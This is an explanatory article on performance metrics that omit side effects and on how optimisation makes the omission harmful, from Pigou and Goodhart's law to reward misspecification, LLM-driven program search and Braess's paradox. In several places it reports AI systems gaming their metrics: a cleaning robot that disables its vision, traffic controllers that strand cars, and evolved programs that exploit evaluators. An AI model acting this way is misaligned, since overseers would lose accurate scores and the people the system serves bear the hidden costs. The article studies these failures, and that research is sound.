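# Performance metrics that omit indirect and system-wide effects: how optimisation turns the omission into harm

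## What a performance metric leaves out

A performance metric is a number that scores how well a person, a firm or a machine does a job. It includes some consequences of an action and omits others. The omitted consequences may fall on outsiders, arise later as other people react, or appear only when many actors do the same thing. Omitting them may do little harm while nobody tries hard to improve the score, but optimisation, the systematic search for whatever scores best, can make the omission harmful.

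Software that drives some of the cars where a slip road joins a highway might be scored on the average speed of all the cars. In an example with invented figures, eighteen cars are on the highway and two are on the slip road, and software drives the front car on the slip road. If that car merges, the traffic slows to make room and all twenty move at 25 metres per second. If it stops and stays on the slip road, the eighteen move at 30, the two stand still, and the average is 27. Stopping therefore scores better. It saves each of the eighteen drivers twenty seconds over three kilometres, but the people in the other two cars never arrive. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers that behaved this way in a traffic simulator.

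The average speed includes the stranded cars, but each counts as zero whether it has stood for a minute or all day, so the score doesn't reflect how long cars wait. Meanwhile, commute times on the slip road grow without limit, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes of a similar simulation.

The true objective here, meaning what the designer or the public wants from the system as a whole, is short journeys for everybody. Average speed is the proxy, the metric that someone optimises in its place. An optimiser is any process that selects actions or designs for a higher proxy score, and it can be a person, such as a trader on a profit-related bonus. In machine learning, the proxy is often a reward, a number that a program receives after it acts. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, and the training procedure shifts its behaviour towards those that bring more reward over time.

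Designers settle for proxies because the true objective is hard to measure or optimise. A video service might want its users to be content but measure clicks or watch-time instead. Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types. Some contain the right quantities but give one of them too little weight. Others substitute a different quantity for the right one, such as speed for commute time. The third type is too narrow in scope. For example, when a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a controller clears them by pushing traffic jams into local streets. The second and third types leave something out of the metric, while the first gives the wrong weight to something the metric already includes.

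### Three kinds of omitted effect

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the actor and is missing from the actor's performance metric. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The owner's accounts record spending on coal and wages, but not what the neighbours pay for extra washing because of the smoke.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, give a formula for the externality of a digital service. Let B be the system's real benefit to people and their surroundings, and B̂ the provider's model of that benefit. A provider that weighs its own interest together with B̂ chooses some configuration θ\*, but would have chosen θ° if it had used B instead. The externality is the difference, ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°), which is negative when people lose. For a class of strictly concave utility functions (roughly, those with smoothly diminishing returns), the loss from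 a very small error in B̂ grows with about the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the loss. This result is reassuring only for small errors, and a home-rental platform makes a large one if it treats its guests fairly but leaves the neighbourhood's tenants out of B̂ entirely.

A second-order effect arises from reactions to an action rather than from the action itself. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, describe a company that wants shorter waits at the office water cooler and assigns each employee a time slot. Waiting times fall, but colleagues who used to meet there no longer talk, collaboration suffers, and the company bears part of the loss. Reactions can also distort the evidence people use to judge a metric. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*,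 recounts the example of crime prediction. Police send more officers to a district because of a forecast, the officers find more crime there, and those findings become training data for the next forecast. The forecast then looks accurate partly because of the extra policing it led to.

A systemic effect arises from how a system's parts interact and affects the whole system, so scoring one part alone cannot reveal it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but suppose everybody has one in a town of fifty restaurants with forty tables each. The first forty users hold all 2,000 tables, and nobody else can book. If they cancel too late for others to book, 1,960 tables stand empty that evening.

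Some system-wide harms are like the factory smoke, many small externalities added together. Others appear only when a system crosses a threshold, and Manheim gives a small model of that case. Each agent i raises its own quantity xᵢ, which is all it can observe. The agents' shared goal equals a + Σxᵢ as long as the total stays at or below a threshold T, and a − Σxᵢ once the total exceeds it. If T is 100 and ten fishing fleets take 10 units each, the goal equals a + 100. If one fleet then takes one more unit, its own metric rises by 1 but the goal falls by 201, to a − 101. Until that last unit, no fleet had harmed another, so an inspector who audited the fleets one by one would have found nothing to charge for. The agents in the model fail even though they are collaborating, because none of them can see the total.

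### Bugs, tampering and stray goals

Other failures can look similar from outside but need different fixes. Kulynych and colleagues borrow a distinction from requirements engineering, the part of software design concerned with what a machine is for. A requirement describes the desired change in the world, a specification describes what the machine should do, and a program carries out the specification. A bug is a fault in the program. Pan and colleagues found one when they trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid and rewarded them for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a fault in the simulator that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. Correcting the simulator would prevent this, but no code correction would help the cars on the slip road, because their program meets its specification and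 the fault lies in the choice of average speed as the metric.

Tampering breaks the link between a score and the thing it measures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. Its score is false, unlike the average speed on the highway. The paper calls the robot's trick "reward hacking" and treats harmful side effects as a separate problem, but Pan and colleagues use the term for the halted car as well. It is more useful to ask whether an accurate reading of the metric would still have rewarded the harm, as it would have on the highway.

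A system may also come to pursue something its designers neither wanted nor rewarded. The closest category in Amodei and colleagues covers systems that have a correct formal objective but behave badly because the training data were poor or the model was not expressive enough. Better training is a sensible remedy for those failures, but not for an incomplete objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The controller that halts the car is an example of the second problem, since it has correctly learned an incomplete reward.

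### Where the idea comes from

The economist Pigou described a static version of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He distinguished an investment's private net product, which the investor receives, from its social net product, which includes the effects on everyone. Medema (2020), a historian of economics, credits him with combining Henry Sidgwick's idea of harmful spillovers with Alfred Marshall's habit of asking what one more unit of something brings. In Pigou's central case, person A serves a paying customer B and incidentally harms others who cannot obtain compensation. For example, rabbits from a game preserve overrun the farm next door, or motor cars wear out the public road. A better contract between A and B would not help the injured people, who are not parties to it, so Pigou proposed taxes and bounties. If the last £100 invested in a factory brings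 its owner £10 but adds £15 to the neighbours' laundry bills, the private net product is £10 and the social net product is minus £5. A £15 tax would make the owner's return equal to the social net product.

He also argued that, in any market, harm to a competitor is not by itself a cost to society. When a better machine undercuts the owners of older ones, buyers gain from lower prices as much as those owners lose, so their loss is no reason to hold the machine back. He came close to describing the systemic effect in a passage on town planning, where he thought that separate speculators would no more produce a good town than separate artists would produce a good picture by painting a square inch each.

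The smoke in Pigou's example is there whether or not anyone manages the factory by its accounts. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, saw that using a measure for control can make the measure itself less reliable. A statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia counts a paper from one of its own conference volumes as the first reference to what is now Goodhart's law. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

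*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets tall players who are less skilled than he hoped. In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, an intervention breaks the causal structure the proxy depended on. In the adversarial form, another party exploits the fact that someone is optimising a known metric.

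A bad proxy may be merely disappointing or actually harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines this question with the simplest possible model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If ξ has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal, so that huge discrepancies are less rare than huge successes, then M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M, and selecting more strongly for M yields worse results. The paper suggests that this strong form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment in which it works. This is a conjecture from a very basic model, but the second-order effects described above are changes of this kind.

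Amodei and colleagues introduced the idea of externalities to machine learning as "negative side effects". Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to everything else, so an optimiser may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every possible breakage. They argue that side effects tend to be bad because people have often arranged the world to suit themselves, and a disturbance moves it away from that arrangement. They treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, so a side effect that everyone likes needs no prevention.

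Manheim extended the analysis from one agent to several and listed five kinds of multi-agent failure. He counts only cases in which an agent damages its own results because of what other agents do, which excludes a factory that prospers while its pollution harms its neighbours. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, as the fishing fleets do. Manheim's examples include two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash, as when researchers with worthwhile projects put effort into competing for grants instead of doing research.

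The remaining entries involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation (also called "adversarial misalignment" in the paper), one party exploits the weaknesses of another's model, for instance by making trades that start a price movement other traders will follow. Input spoofing and filtering means planting false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hiding true evidence. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer the victim runs on and alters its reward, data or output. Accidental steering and coordination failure can occur without ill will and are the failures most closely related to the problem of omission. Manheim supports the scheme with toy models and scattered examples, but does not measure how often each failure occurs.

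Hammond and colleagues found his focus on over-optimisation helpful but too narrow to capture every risk, and they sorted failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is failure among agents with different goals, where some other outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as between sellers in a market. Their report then names seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

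- information asymmetries
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops
- difficulties of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack
- multi-agent security

The stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 appears in the report as a case of both network effects and destabilising dynamics.

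In an experiment described in the report, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the test is small, but each driver followed the convention it was trained on, and the problem arose only from pairing them. As evidence about conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the fifteen models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

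Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. In those cases the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want, so more capable agents may make matters worse.

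## Why optimisation worsens what the metric omits

A capable optimiser can also do harm when it works alone. It needs resources such as time, money, road space or computer memory to raise its score, and it can often take them from something the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and worked out when the resulting loss has no limit.

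### A world with one shared budget

Their model describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes, and more of any attribute raises the state's true value to one person, U(s). The attributes are subject to a shared constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through an AI agent, which the paper calls a robot. She gives it a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the constraint, and eventually brings the proxy as close as it can to its highest attainable value. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

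Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

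Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, and the true value, the sum of all four attributes, is 16. As the service shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, is then 10, and it can still rise to about 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero. At that point the true value is also about 14.1, below the initial 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the results of using every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair ended in a net loss.

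### The theorem and its proof

Their first result concerns a robot that settles on a final state. In that state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled. This outcome need not be terrible, because the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of true value u, however low, the set of affordable states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than u. When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy that rises continuously with its attributes eventually brings the true value down to u or below, for any chosen u, provided the floor of at least one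 omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof uses the same exchange. The feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can reduce the omitted attribute slightly and increase an included one, provided the floor allows it. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside. A robot that keeps approaching the best attainable score must therefore eventually leave the set, and every feasible state outside it is worth less than u.

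The converse also holds. If the collection is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path for the robot along which the score rises as far as possible while the true value keeps returning to u or better.

Under the theorem, an incomplete proxy leads to a given loss only if the attributes can fall low enough, so not every incomplete proxy is disastrous. In the recommendation example, no attribute can fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

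Compactness is hard to recognise in practice, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is sufficient and easier to interpret. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. The collection is compact if three things hold:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
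- a further unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum

The first is diminishing returns, or a growing sacrifice for each further gain. People who already have a lot of something gain little from more of it, while the things they gave up become more valuable to them.

### A worked example

Two attributes, a and b, share a budget, so a + b = 10. The true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the proxy is a alone. The last two columns give the true value's sensitivity to each attribute, 1/a and 1/b.

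| a (the proxy) | b | True value | Sensitivity of a | Sensitivity of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 100 |

At first a is scarce, and moving budget to it helps. The true value peaks at (5, 5), where both attributes are equally sensitive, and then falls. At (8, 2) it is back to 2.77 although the proxy has quadrupled. The move from 9 to 9.99 raises the proxy by only 11% and costs 4.5 units of true value. As b approaches zero the true value falls without limit, while the proxy never exceeds 10. (The logarithm puts the bottomless drop at a floor of zero. In the theorem the value function is finite everywhere, and the loss grows as the floor itself moves down.)

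Anyone who compared the proxy with the true value between *a* = 2 and *a* = 5 would have seen both rise. A good early record is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will remain safe under stronger optimisation.

### When the omission is harmless

The harm in this example arises mostly because a and b share a budget. Suppose instead that a has its own budget of 10 and b stays at 8 whatever happens to a. The optimiser then raises a from 2 to 10, and the true value rises from 2.77 to 4.38, so the omission does no harm. Unused room in a shared budget delays the harm. From (2, 3), with half the budget unused, the optimiser can reach (7, 3) before it has to reduce b. A firm floor also limits the damage. If a law kept b at 3 or more, the optimiser would stop at (7, 3), where the true value is 3.04, still higher than at (2, 8).

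An omitted attribute may also rise and fall with the proxy. If b always equalled a, the optimiser would raise both to 5 and reach the best possible state without measuring b. Relying on such a link is risky because the optimiser may be able to break it. People often watch videos for longer because they enjoy them, so watch-time tracks contentment reasonably well until a recommender finds videos that hold attention for other reasons.

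Harm can also occur without competition for a resource. The factory in Pigou's example has no use for its neighbours' clean air, and the smoke is a by-product. But if each extra unit of output destroys one unit of clean air, a + b = 10 still holds and the table still applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser cannot cause this harm if it is restricted to states in which the omitted attributes keep their starting values, since every gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true value. They add that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, as impact penalties aim to do. Their model contains only one person and one robot, so bystanders count only as far as that person's true value includes them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to later work. Nobody in the model reacts to the robot,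 so the model explains the loss from omitted attributes better than it explains feedback or crowd effects.

### Revising the proxy along the way

Designers usually revisit a metric after choosing it. In an extended version of the model, the person inspects the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Inspection alone can't guarantee that the true value will rise. In the worst case, a robot could raise an attribute in the proxy by a tiny amount ε and cut an omitted one by 1/ε. If ε is small enough, the true value falls no matter how briefly the robot runs. The only safe policy in that case is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero.

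The person's prospects improve if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. She can then put the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy and treat the others as fixed at their present levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that within some neighbourhood of the present state, every efficient gain in this proxy is also a gain in true value. She has to revise the proxy before the robot leaves that neighbourhood, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for her to do so.

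In the worked example, the outcome depends on how far the robot shifts the world between inspections. At (2, 8) the person chooses a as the proxy. If the robot shifts one unit at a time, she sees the sensitivities become equal at (5, 5) and stops there, with a true value of 3.22. If it shifts four units, it overshoots to (6, 4). She changes the proxy to b, and the next shift returns the world to its starting point. If it shifts seven units, it reaches (9, 1), where the true value is already below its starting level when she first looks.

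With many attributes, this method guarantees improvement only until the J + 1 most sensitive ones are equally sensitive, which may be far from the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee the best state only by combining both remedies. The robot leaves omitted attributes untouched, and each new proxy includes the attributes that are currently the most and least sensitive. These guarantees assume that a person knows how much each attribute currently matters, which is demanding because designers often omit an attribute when they can't measure it.

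### Stronger optimisers in simulation

The theorem gives no way to predict where the true value will peak or how abruptly it will fall. Pan and colleagues studied this question experimentally in 2022, with networks and simulators that are small by present standards. Their four settings were road traffic, the Atari game Riverraid, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and a simulated Covid epidemic with a population based on Austin, Texas. The agent sets the patient's insulin dose, and in the epidemic it tightens or relaxes social distancing. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies across these settings, trained agents on each, and scored the results by a true reward they had also defined.

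They made the optimiser stronger mainly by making the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large, depending on the setting. They also trained some agents for longer, let some choose their actions more finely, and gave some better information.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a threshold where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of the sudden falls occurred in traffic, where one proxy penalised lane changes too little, another used speed instead of commute time, and a third measured speed only near the merge. The fourth occurred in the epidemic, where the proxy omitted political cost.

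The merging cars are an example of such a transition. Most vehicles in the simulator follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car ahead. The learned controller observes its own cars and their neighbours, and sets its own cars' acceleration. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the mean speed high. The controller that the researchers used as a trustworthy reference for this proxy had a single hidden layer of four units. One of the authors could confidently label 23 of the controllers trained on this proxy, and judged seven of them problematic.

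The logarithms in the worked example fall along a smooth curve, so they don't explain the sudden change. A likely explanation is that merging and stopping are separate strategies with little between them, so a network's behaviour switches as soon as it can find the one that scores higher. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from smaller models would therefore miss some failures.

The other ways of strengthening the optimiser had similar but weaker effects. With finer control of acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. When more testing for infection gave the epidemic agent better information, the true reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the proxy reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that underweighted smooth flying, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not lowered it.

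For four proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. One of these proxies, in Riverraid, rewarded surviving with little shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they collected more points. The omitted quantity rose with the proxy, as in the harmless case above.

Designers cannot rely on a proxy's correlation with the true objective to reveal that optimising it will do harm. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over thirty runs for each of a set of trained agents, and found it positive in most of the cases where optimisation did harm. It was negative only for their best-known example, the proxy that replaced commute time with speed at the merge.

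They also tried to detect misbehaving agents automatically, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted one. A detector's score was how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspect than a good one, so random guessing would score 50%. Each of the detectors shown in their main results scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, though the best scores approached 90%.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true objective for a poorer patient. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more, but a patient who could afford it might well prefer it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of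 restriction low. It scored worse only because the true reward included an assumed political penalty for acting before the public could see the danger. The traffic results are harder to dispute, because few people would accept cars being permanently stopped on the slip road.

### Programs written by AI search

More recent evidence comes from software that schedules work, stores data and shares out hardware in computer systems. Researchers now let language models rewrite such programs, and Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, describe the method as a loop. A person supplies a working program, a description of the task and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program on a fixed set of test workloads and returns a score. The loop then repeats the following steps:

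1. A prompt generator combines the description with some earlier attempts and their scores.
2. A language model proposes a changed program.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the program and selects which attempts to show the model next.

The loop stops when a program is good enough, the money runs out or the researcher intervenes. Most of the eleven case studies in the paper took a few hours and cost no more than $20. One search placed language models on graphics processors 18.5% more cheaply than the best published method. *Let the Barbarians In*, a follow-up by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), tested three search frameworks on ten tasks, including congestion control for data centres. The saving on the same placement task reached 20.9%, but on another task, moving data between clouds, the searches did not improve on the human design.

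Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems suit this method because researchers can easily verify a solution by running the program and measuring its performance. That holds for whatever the evaluator measures, but a person still has to decide what to measure. They accept this point and conclude in the sequel that "generated solutions are only as strong as their evaluators".

A case from Cheng and colleagues shows how much one term in the score can matter. Some language models consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and a balancing program copies the busy ones onto several processors. The evaluator scored balancing programs equally on how evenly they spread the load and how fast they ran. The initial open-source program took about 540 milliseconds to rebalance, and an unpublished one from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6. The search produced a program that took 3.7 milliseconds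 and balanced the load equally well. Cheng and colleagues still struggled to decide how much weight to give speed relative to balance.

In a second case they searched for a good order in which to run database transactions, scored by the total time the transactions take. In one version of the task, the scheduler's own running time could grow only in proportion to the number of transactions, and the search rediscovered the best known method. A second version lifted that limit, and the search found an order that took 34% less time according to the case study (the paper's summary of results gives 20%). However, the new scheduler's running time grows with the square of the number of transactions, so scheduling ten times as many takes roughly a hundred times as long. The first version also hid some information from the scheduler, so the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests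 that part of the gain came from letting the scheduler run longer, which the score did not count.

### Hidden weaknesses in evolved programs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, searched systematically for such harms. They collected thirty programs, the highest-scoring from each search, produced by three search frameworks and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) on five tasks. Their tool, AIChilles, runs each evolved program and the human-written original on the same inputs, looking for valid inputs on which the evolved program does worse.

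The tool first reads the evaluator's code to work out which workloads are possible, and a language model infers rules such as "each model must fit on one processor". Separate AI agents then search for crashes, slow execution, heavy memory use and poor solutions. Each agent alters a promising workload and favours changes that make the program run its lines of code in a new pattern. A weakness the agents report counts only if running both programs confirms it.

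AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses. Nearly three quarters concerned running time (25) or memory (11), while 7 concerned correctness (crashes and invalid results) and 6 the quality of the solution. A single valid workload is enough to establish a weakness, and the user chooses how much slower counts as too slow. The total therefore shows that bad cases exist, but not how often a working system would meet them.

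The placement task, which Zhou and colleagues began with, shows most clearly how raising a program's score can make the program worse. Prism runs several language models on a shared cluster of graphics processors. While generating text, each model stores intermediate results in a memory cache to avoid recomputing them. Prism calculates the pressure on a processor by dividing the demand on the models placed there by the memory left for caches. The evaluator takes the highest pressure on any processor in each test, averages these values across the tests and inverts the average, so a higher score means a less severe bottleneck. The score doesn't include how long the program takes to choose a placement.

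The human-written program has 45 lines. It sorts the models by demand and puts each on the lowest-pressure processor that has room for it, which takes about M × G steps for M models and G processors. The search framework OpenEvolve produced a 66-line version that also compares every candidate processor with all the others, which takes about M × G² steps. With 100 models and 50 processors, the count rises from 5,000 to 250,000. Another framework, Engram, produced a 456-line program that tries many orders and rules for placing the models, then repeatedly tests swaps between pairs of processors. A cluster of 50 processors has 1,225 such pairs. Engram's program scored higher on the original tests, but its running time increased much faster as the cluster grew.

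Slow placement is harmful because the load on a live cluster keeps changing. Request rates shift, operators add or remove models, and the available memory varies, so the system has to compute new placements while it serves users. Suppose demand changes every two minutes and the program needs five to compute a placement. Until it finishes, the cluster runs on an old placement, so the overloaded processor stays overloaded and users wait. By the time the new placement arrives, the load it was computed for has changed. A program that scores better at relieving pressure can therefore increase the pressure on a live cluster. The evaluator would not detect this effect, because it scores each placement against the load used to compute it. Zhou and colleagues measured the growth in running time but inferred its effect on a live cluster.

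Transaction scheduling had a similar problem, with both memory and time. The original scheduler keeps one partial schedule and tries a small fixed number of next steps. One evolved version stores every partial schedule it has explored and copies schedules as it searches. On a busy database, the stored schedules compete with the database for memory, and a transaction that should finish in milliseconds may wait while the scheduler looks for a slightly better order.

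### Omitted costs and overfitting

Some of the 49 weaknesses come instead from overfitting, which is when a program does well on the workloads used to score it and badly on others. More varied tests would expose overfitting without any change to the metric, but they would not expose an effect the metric omits, such as running time, however many workloads the evaluator includes.

OpenEvolve's placement program makes slow comparisons, and the score omits the time they take. The program also overfits to the test workloads by giving priority to large models. When a cluster has many small models in heavy demand, it can place them worse than the original program does, even by the original score.

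Wider tests would also have caught a crash in the expert-balancing task. The original program copies one overloaded expert at a time and recalculates the load after each copy. An evolved version fills slots in batches of up to twenty from a list it draws up once. With only eight experts to copy and 288 places to fill, the list runs out and the program crashes. Even when the program doesn't crash, the list may be out of date after the first few copies, and the load ends up less evenly spread.

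The two causes can also combine. The evaluator for expert balancing measures running time, yet AIChilles found a running-time weakness in a later round of programs evolved for that task. The tests may have been too small to reveal the delay. Zhou and colleagues classify weaknesses by their symptoms, so not all 25 cases of slow running result from a metric that omits running time. The most convincing examples of that omission come from model placement and transaction scheduling, where the scores contain no term for the program's own running time.

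### What remained after the penalties

Zhou and colleagues next tried to prevent the weaknesses, using the framework AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They explicitly asked the model in the prompt to avoid all four kinds of weakness, but each kind still appeared in at least one task. They then put AIChilles inside the loop. After each new program, the tool searched for weaknesses for 100 rounds. Any weakness it found brought a penalty of −100, and the model received the workload that exposed it as feedback.

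AIChilles found no remaining weaknesses in the final programs, but much of the improvement disappeared. Higher scores are better in every row except the last.

| Task | Human program | Search on the score alone | Search with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Reordering tables for language models | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
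| Balancing experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Moving data between clouds (cost) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

With weaknesses penalised, a gain of about a fifth in model placement fell to nothing, and a gain of nearly half in transaction scheduling fell to 3.9%. The table shows that, in these searches, most of the advertised improvement on those two tasks depended on changes that also brought weaknesses. The original gains may still be useful to some people, because the penalty applied to a weakness on any valid workload, including ones that a particular user might never meet, and somebody who plans a schedule once a night may accept a slower program for a better result.

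By contrast, the score for expert balancing rose by 0.012 after the penalties. Feedback about failures may have steered the search towards a better design. The rise may also be due to chance, since repeated runs of some frameworks on this task varied by about 0.01 in the sequel by Cheng and colleagues.

When Zhou and colleagues reported their findings to them, the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram acknowledged that a stronger search may exploit a score-only evaluator more aggressively. The same concern applies to the repaired loop. AIChilles supplied the penalties, which made it part of the metric that the search optimised, and it also judged the final programs. Its failure to find weaknesses in them is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clean result from a separate test would be.

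## Costs imposed on other users: network routing and Braess's paradox

The harm from the evolved programs fell mainly on the systems that used them. When many users share a network, a metric can instead omit the harm each user does to the others. Each user may then make the best choice by their own measure, and all may end up worse off.

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that machines called routers pass from one to the next. Many networks use shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its packets along the known path to their destination with the lowest total on some measure, such as delay. The delay on a link usually grows with traffic, so a packet that joins a busy link slows the packets already using it. A router that chooses paths by delay compares the delays for its own packets but doesn't count the delay they add for others.

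### Private cost and social cost

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) illustrates the omitted cost to other users with two source routers, X and Y, each with one packet to send. X can use router A or B, and Y can use B or C. The cost per packet is a(z) at A and b(z) at B when z packets pass through that router.

Suppose Y has chosen B. If X chooses B as well, X's packet costs b(2), and shortest-path routing compares this private cost with a(1), the cost of using A. But the total cost at B rises from b(1) for one packet to 2b(2) for two. X's choice therefore adds

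2b(2) − b(1) = b(2) + [b(2) − b(1)].

The part in brackets is the external cost, the extra delay for Y's packet. The whole sum is the marginal social cost, and X should choose A whenever a(1) is lower than that.

Suppose b(1) is 3, b(2) is 6 and a(1) is 8. X chooses B because 6 is less than 8, and the total is 12. If X had chosen A, the total would have been 8 + 3 = 11. The marginal social cost of B was 9, but X counted only 6 of it.

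With z other packets at B, the external cost is z × [b(z + 1) − b(z)]. Sending less traffic at a time does not remove the problem, because X's private cost and the harm to others shrink in proportion, leaving the comparison just as wrong. As the amount X sends approaches zero, the external cost per unit of traffic approaches x·b′(x), where x is the traffic at B and b′ is the slope of the cost.

The total cost is the sum of all the packets' private costs. Wolpert and Tumer point out that this total need not fall when every router acts to reduce its own share, because a router can lower its own share while raising the others by more.

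### A new road that slows everybody

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate Braess's paradox with six travellers going from town S to town D. There are two routes, one through junction P and the other through junction Q. The cost of each road depends on x, the number of travellers on it:

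- S to P, and Q to D: 10x
- P to D, and S to Q: 50 + x
- the new road, from P to Q: 10 + x

Before the new road opens, three travellers take each route. Each spends 30 units of time on one road and 53 on the other, 83 in all, so the total for the six is 498. The new road adds a third route, S–P–Q–D, which avoids both of the slower roads.

| Travellers via P / via Q / on the new road | Cost via P | Cost via Q | Cost by the new road | Total |
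|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 / 0 | 83 | 83 | – | 498 |
| 2 / 3 / 1 | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
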